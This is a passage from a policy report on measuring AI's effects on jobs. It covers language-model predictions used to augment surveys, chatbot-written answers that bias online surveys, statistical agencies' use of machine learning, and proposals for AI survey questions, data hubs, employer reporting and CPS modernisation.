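No model comes near that for most survey questions. Wei and Zhu (2026) tried the method in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* on 83 questions from two large US surveys, one on health and one on social attitudes. They combined the real answers with predictions for more than three million people in the American Community Survey. Models trained on earlier answers to the same questions improved the surveys' precision as much as adding 7 to 12 percent more respondents would. The gain from the best language models was equivalent to adding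 less than 3 percent more respondents.

The gains were larger for some questions, up to about 36 percent for measures such as self-rated health, which depends strongly on age and income. The language models, such as GPT-5-mini, were not the strongest available, and better ones might add more. But age, sex, education and income don't determine most opinions and habits, so even a model that used them perfectly would leave much unexplained.

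Language models are most useful when a question is new. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted answers about as well without any training answers as a conventional model trained on nearly 1,000. That could help with a new question on AI use, which would have no earlier answers to train on.

The method would recover some of the precision that the US household survey has lost to falling response rates. In the earlier example of young workers in exposed jobs, falling response raised the smallest detectable change in unemployment from 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points. A model that explained 10 percent of the differences in unemployment among these workers would lower it to about 2.3. Even 10 percent is generous, since these workers already share an age group and a type of job.

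The correction does not reduce nonresponse bias. Suppose 40 percent of people answer the survey, and 37 percent of them use AI at work, while 42 percent of those who don't answer do. The true figure is 40 percent, but the correction would still give 37 percent, because the model's errors can be measured only for people who answered. Wei and Zhu make the same point about their own method. This is a serious limit, because falling response rates are the main reason for wanting a replacement.

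### When AI answers the survey

Corrections of this kind also assume that people answered the survey themselves, but some volunteers in paid online surveys now have a chatbot answer for them. In *Hybrid Panels*, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026) asked 1,201 people in Germany in June 2026 whether they used AI in their work on the survey platform Prolific. Six percent said they used it to write or choose answers, 73 percent said they did not use it, and most of the others used it only to polish their wording. People have a reason to hide this, so 6 percent is probably too low, although a spot check of the written answers found little sign of additional AI use.

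Other measurements are much higher. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Westwood in which more than a third of Prolific users admitted using a language model to answer open-ended questions. These questions take the most effort, so people are more likely to get help with them. In the same study, AI programs that filled in whole surveys passed 99.8 percent of the standard checks for inattentive respondents. Wang and colleagues also cite an online mapping survey in which about 40 percent of submissions were fraudulent, though such fraud doesn't always involve AI.

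Chatbot-written answers bias a survey estimate much as nonresponse does. Suppose 20 percent of people would answer yes to a question and a chatbot answers yes 60 percent of the time. If chatbots write 6 percent of the answers, the estimate is 2.4 points too high. If they write a third, it is about 13 points too high, and collecting more answers the same way won't reduce the error.

Official surveys are better protected from fabricated answers than surveys anyone can join, because the agency chooses whom to ask. People can't sign up repeatedly for the US household survey to earn money, and interviewers collect most of its answers. The risk is greater for surveys that people fill in online, such as the Census Bureau's business survey on AI use. Johnson and Williams warn that paying people to take part, a common remedy for low response, would attract fabricated answers, and that people required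 by law to respond could have a chatbot invent their answers. They give no measured rate of fabrication for any federal survey, and an agency would find one hard to obtain.

Romberg and colleagues want to build a panel in which both people and language models answer questions, with the human answers used to correct the models. Of the respondents who were told about it, 69 percent said they would probably join, compared with 83 percent for an ordinary panel. Those willing to join had a more favourable view of AI, so the panel could overstate how many people use AI even if the method for combining the answers worked perfectly.

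### How statistical agencies use machine learning

Agencies have long used models to fill gaps in their data. BLS uses one to allow for new firms, and Britain's statistical office estimated unemployment from tax and benefit records when it suspended its survey. Newer methods mostly replace office work rather than respondents. The Census Bureau, for example, uses language models to assign occupation codes, but a person still describes the job.

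Checking answers for mistakes is another such task, and it can take up to a fifth of the resources that go into producing a statistic. Staff at Spain's statistical institute describe a way of choosing which answers to check (Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*). They train a model on past records, before and after staff corrected them, to estimate the chance that a new answer is wrong. Then they calculate:

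priority = number of people the respondent represents × chance that the answer is wrong

Someone who represents 2,000 others and has a 10 percent chance of an error gets a priority of 200, while someone who represents 500 people and has a 30 percent chance gets 150. Staff check the first person before the second, because a mistake in the first case would change the published figure more. The institute has used this method on the occupation-based measure of social class in its health survey.

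The institute has also worked on predicting the answers of people outside the sample, which comes closer to replacing a survey. It estimates a total by adding the real answers from the sample to a model's predictions for everyone else. To find out how wrong the total might be, staff hide some of the real answers, train the model on the rest, and compare its predictions with the hidden answers. They repeat this with many random splits.

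In a simulation with an artificial population of 1,000 and samples of 100, this cut the average squared error to about 41 percent of the standard estimate's. Real surveys would usually gain less, because the artificial data included a characteristic, known for everyone, that predicted the answer well. The error calculation is valid even if the model is poor, but only because the agency picked the 100 people at random and got answers from them.

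## What has been proposed to keep official data fit for these uses?

Estimates from private data and language models still have to be corrected against official counts, so most proposals would extend or repair the official system. The most common proposals are to ask more about AI in surveys, and these have support in both US parties. Winning back survey respondents would cost more. Few proposals would protect the agencies from political pressure.

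### New questions about AI

Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, makes eleven recommendations, most of which build on existing surveys or records. His summary lists the benefits of each but no costs.

| Approach | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Ask more | AI questions every year in the Annual Business Survey and more often in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS); AI questions in the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the survey of job openings |
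| Add detail | Occupations in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators; a count of new AI businesses |
| Join records | Firms' answers on AI with records of their workers; university records with graduates' later jobs; the federal directory of new hires with the workforce indicators |
| Use AI companies' data | Agreements between AI labs and statistical agencies; a standard format for usage data |
| Support research | Detailed studies using the joined records |

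Linking firms' survey answers with their workers' records would probably do the most to show whether AI affects jobs. The Census Bureau already holds both, so no business would have to fill in another form. Researchers would still have to account for firms that adopt AI while expanding or restructuring for other reasons. Linking data held by different agencies is slower because each link needs a negotiated agreement, which can take years. A 2018 law required the White House budget office to write rules that would speed this up, but Bowen and colleagues found that it had not published even a draft by December 2025.

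The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) proposes three monthly questions for the CPS. Interviewers would ask whether people had used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provided it. The questions would take little of people's time, about 375 hours a month in total if they took half a minute per person and the sample included about 45,000 workers.

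The same people already report their jobs, hours and pay, so researchers could connect AI use to what happens to a worker. But unemployed people can't use AI at work, so researchers would have to check whether those who used it one month still had a job the next. If 34,000 workers answered in both months, 40 percent of them used AI, and 1 percent of non-users lost their jobs, the survey could detect a difference once the job-loss rate among users reached about 1.2 percent, assuming a simple random sample. Among 1,000 young programmers, the rate would have to reach roughly 2.3 percent. The questions would therefore measure AI use well for the whole country, but researchers would learn little from them about the narrow groups that worry economists most.

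The foundation also wants a longer set of questions once a year, including one about how many extra hours people would need to do the same work without AI. A separate proposal would add questions about AI to the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows the same people for decades. BLS will begin interviewing a new group of young people for it in 2027. If the first interviews leave out AI, researchers will have no record of how these people used it at the start of their careers.

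In spring 2026, nine senators from both parties asked for better data on AI, following an instruction to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in that year's budget. BLS told Congress in April that a later redesign of the Current Population Survey could help measure AI's effects on work, but it is prioritizing an online version of the survey.

### Occupations in the tax records

Employers' quarterly unemployment insurance filings list almost every worker's pay, but most states don't ask for occupation. The foundation wants states to collect occupation, hours and place of work as well. Brookings' *Measuring a dynamic economy* also supports adding occupation, because the data behind the headline jobs figures identify industries but not occupations.

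The senators had suggested collecting similar details through the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey. Only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete that survey each month, and a longer form could lead more of them to stop responding. The tax filings cover nearly everyone, so an economist could follow programmers aged 22 to 25 in a single state.

Employers would have to match their job titles to standard codes, which takes work and produces mistakes. Language models could help, as they already do at the Census Bureau. The bigger obstacle is that states control the filings. A House committee's draft for fiscal 2027 recommends that the Labor Department write common standards, but Congress would have to pay states or pass a law to get every state to take part.

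### The AI Workforce Research Hub

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the Labor Department to set up a research hub with BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The hub was supposed to publish regular analyses and plan for different levels of AI impact. In April 2026 the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, told FedScoop that it would open in "the coming months" and become "the central source of truth" on AI and work (*Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*, 2026).

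The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* lists 41 founding partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Walmart and Ramp. In August the acting labor secretary, Keith Sonderling, said the department had signed data-sharing agreements with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). He promised to publish the findings. Thirteen months after the Action Plan, the hub had not yet published results.

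The companies' data could show changes in AI use much sooner than a survey. But The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* warns that companies which volunteer may not be typical, and that those with the most sensitive job cuts may decline to take part. Several partners also sell AI, so they have an interest in how the results look. Sonderling, whose department will publish the findings, expects AI to change jobs more than it eliminates them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* suggests having independent economists analyse the combined data and report regularly to Congress and the public. That would make the findings easier to trust, especially if outside researchers could repeat the analysis.

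### Should employers have to report on AI?

Some members of Congress want to require companies to report data instead of relying on volunteers. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make certain employers report layoffs, hiring, unfilled posts and retraining that result substantially from AI. The Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that under this bill companies could choose whether to share data on adopting AI but would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The bill would also write the research hub into law and add AI questions to federal surveys. A Senate subcommittee discussed it on 29 July 2026. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

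Kertai (2026), in *Getting AI’s Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data*, opposes new reporting duties and prefers studies and larger surveys. AI usually changes people's tasks before it changes the number of jobs, so reports on layoffs would miss its early effects. Employees often start using chatbots without telling their employers, who would then report too little AI use. Employers also worry about revealing trade secrets and personnel records.

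The argument about accuracy is the strongest. Mandatory reports would cover companies that don't report voluntarily, but employers are poor judges of why jobs disappear, as the old BLS survey of mass layoffs showed for jobs lost to trade. Requiring employers to list each worker's occupation would work better, because they know the occupations and researchers could look for the cause of the losses themselves.

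### AI in the national accounts

The Brookings plan begins with an index of how intensively businesses use generative AI, an idea it credits to the policy group SeedAI. AI companies already count tokens, the short pieces of text their models process. Under the plan, they would convert these counts to a common unit and report totals by industry and region, without naming customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, would write the rules.

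Such an index would distinguish a florist who used AI to write one advertisement from a bank that uses it in every department, which the BTOS can't do. But tokens are a poor measure of useful work. If a firm switches from a model that answers a question in 500 tokens to one that reasons for 5,000, its measured use rises tenfold even though it asks the same questions. The index would also miss firms that run downloadable models on their own computers.

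In the longer term, Brookings wants the national accounts to list AI chips, data centres and cloud services separately, to treat AI services as something businesses buy to produce their output, and to measure the time AI saves at work and at home. It also suggests using AI test scores to adjust software prices for quality. If a subscription costs $30 in both years but the service gets 20 percent better, the price index would fall by about 17 percent and measured real output would rise by 20 percent. But it is hard to decide what counts as 20 percent better. A model can score far higher on a mathematics test without helping an accountant any more than before, and companies could tune their models to whichever tests the agency chose.

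Brookings cites the government's digital economy account as a precedent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has since ended that account for lack of money, so a larger set of AI accounts would need a more secure budget.

### Getting more people to answer

The CPS samples 60,000 households, as it did in 1981, although the population it covers has grown by 61 percent. Twenty years ago, the survey could detect a monthly change of 0.18 percentage points in the unemployment rate. It now needs two months of data to do so, according to the plan BLS sent Congress in April 2026, *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey*.

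BLS and the Census Bureau want to let people answer online, which some households have asked for and which costs less than a visit. But people may answer differently on a screen than they do to an interviewer. If a web form led more people to say they had looked for work, measured unemployment would rise even if the economy had not changed.

The agencies therefore propose to run a second survey of 45,000 households alongside the official one for about 18 months. With two months of data, they could detect a difference of 0.25 percentage points between the two unemployment rates. They did the same with 12,000 households before the last major redesign, in 1994. The Census Bureau did not run the old and new versions side by side when it reworded its business question on AI, so economists can't tell how much of the jump in AI use was real.

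After the test, the agencies would add the second sample to the official one. If they kept all of the roughly 40,000 eligible households and 64 percent answered, the smallest detectable change in the earlier example of young workers would fall from 2.5 to 1.9 percentage points. Any nonresponse bias would remain unless the web form reached people who now refuse. The web form would also make it easier for people to have a chatbot answer for them.

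The plan would cost about $60 million a year, about 8 percent of the BLS budget, although the two agencies would share the work. The House bill for fiscal 2027 would give BLS only $8 million more and take about $30 million from the Census Bureau's regular surveys.

The agencies ran a first field test in 2025, with about 16,000 respondents, and planned a smaller one for 2026. The Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey (CPS) 2023 Modernization Efforts* gives 2027 as the target for online answers, and a notice quoted in The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026) gives 2027 to 2028. But the April plan adds online answers to the official figures only in its third year, which would be 2029 at the earliest if the second survey began in 2027. Launching without the second survey would meet the earlier date, but BLS warns that it could then be unable to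 explain a jump in unemployment, or even to publish figures for some months.

The Department of Agriculture has already tried a simpler remedy, surveying more farmers. The larger sample reduced the noise in its June 2026 crop survey but can't correct for farmers who refuse to respond because they don't trust the department.

### Protecting the agencies' independence

In a December 2025 report for the American Statistical Association, Bowen and colleagues add nine recommendations to the 15 they made in 2024. The government has carried out very few of the earlier ones. Bowen and colleagues now ask the administration to exempt the statistical agencies from its hiring freeze and to bring back the outside advisory committees. They want Congress to fund research on better methods and to stop waiting for individual members to champion an agency before raising its budget. They also want every survey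 reviewed regularly, so that agencies can drop the least useful ones when Congress asks for new ones. The 2024 report recommended letting all the agencies speak directly to Congress, which some departments don't allow.

Hiring has partly resumed, and the House and Senate have rejected most of the proposed cuts. The advisory committees matter more for independence, because outside experts who regularly discuss an agency's methods are likely to notice an odd change to them. But most of the new recommendations concern money, staff and coordination, and neither these nor the PREPARE Act's main provisions would stop a president from dismissing another commissioner.

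For now, much depends on personal promises that successors would not have to keep. Brett Matsumoto, the BLS commissioner, has made one about changes in method, and Sonderling has promised more openness about revisions.

### What forecasters and AI developers can do themselves

Forecasters can protect themselves from missing and revised figures without waiting for Congress, and some already do.

| Safeguard | Who already does it | Where it is missing |
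|---|---|---|
| Name a fallback in case a figure never appears | US Treasury, Kalshi | Polymarket's October 2025 inflation contracts |
| Score against a fixed vintage | MACROCAST, Kalshi | ForecastBench |
| Keep dated copies of data | St. Louis Fed, in ALFRED | Programs that save only the latest values |
| Compare independent sources | Academic researchers | Most chatbot answers |

The best fallback depends on what the forecast is for. A bond or a bet has to pay out, and a formula like the Treasury's works well for this because everyone can calculate the result in advance. A test of forecasting skill can drop the question, as long as its rules say so before anyone makes a forecast.

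If ForecastBench scored its payroll questions against both the first release and a later figure, readers could tell whether a model was good at predicting the economy or only the agency's first estimate. However, a researcher would have to wait until February 2028 to score a forecast for September 2026 against the count from tax records.

The 123 monthly series in MACROCAST's test, with about 800 months each, take up less than one megabyte, so a developer could easily save a copy of them all every month. Each copy should include the download date and the agency's notes, which contain warnings such as INDEC's about its 2007–2015 price index. It should also mark any estimated value, such as the Cleveland Fed's figure for October 2025, so that nobody trains a model on it as official data.

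Comparing sources takes more care because many private figures depend on official ones. ADP adjusts its job estimates to the tax count each year, so agreement between the two is not evidence that the tax count is right. Online prices are a better check on an official price index because researchers collect them separately. A developer could have an assistant report both figures whenever they differ by much more than usual. The threshold needs testing, since ADP's monthly job growth was within 25 percent of the BLS figure in only 46 percent of months. A warning set at that level would appear in more than half of months, and users would soon ignore it. Comparing twelve-month totals would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to catch a false figure.
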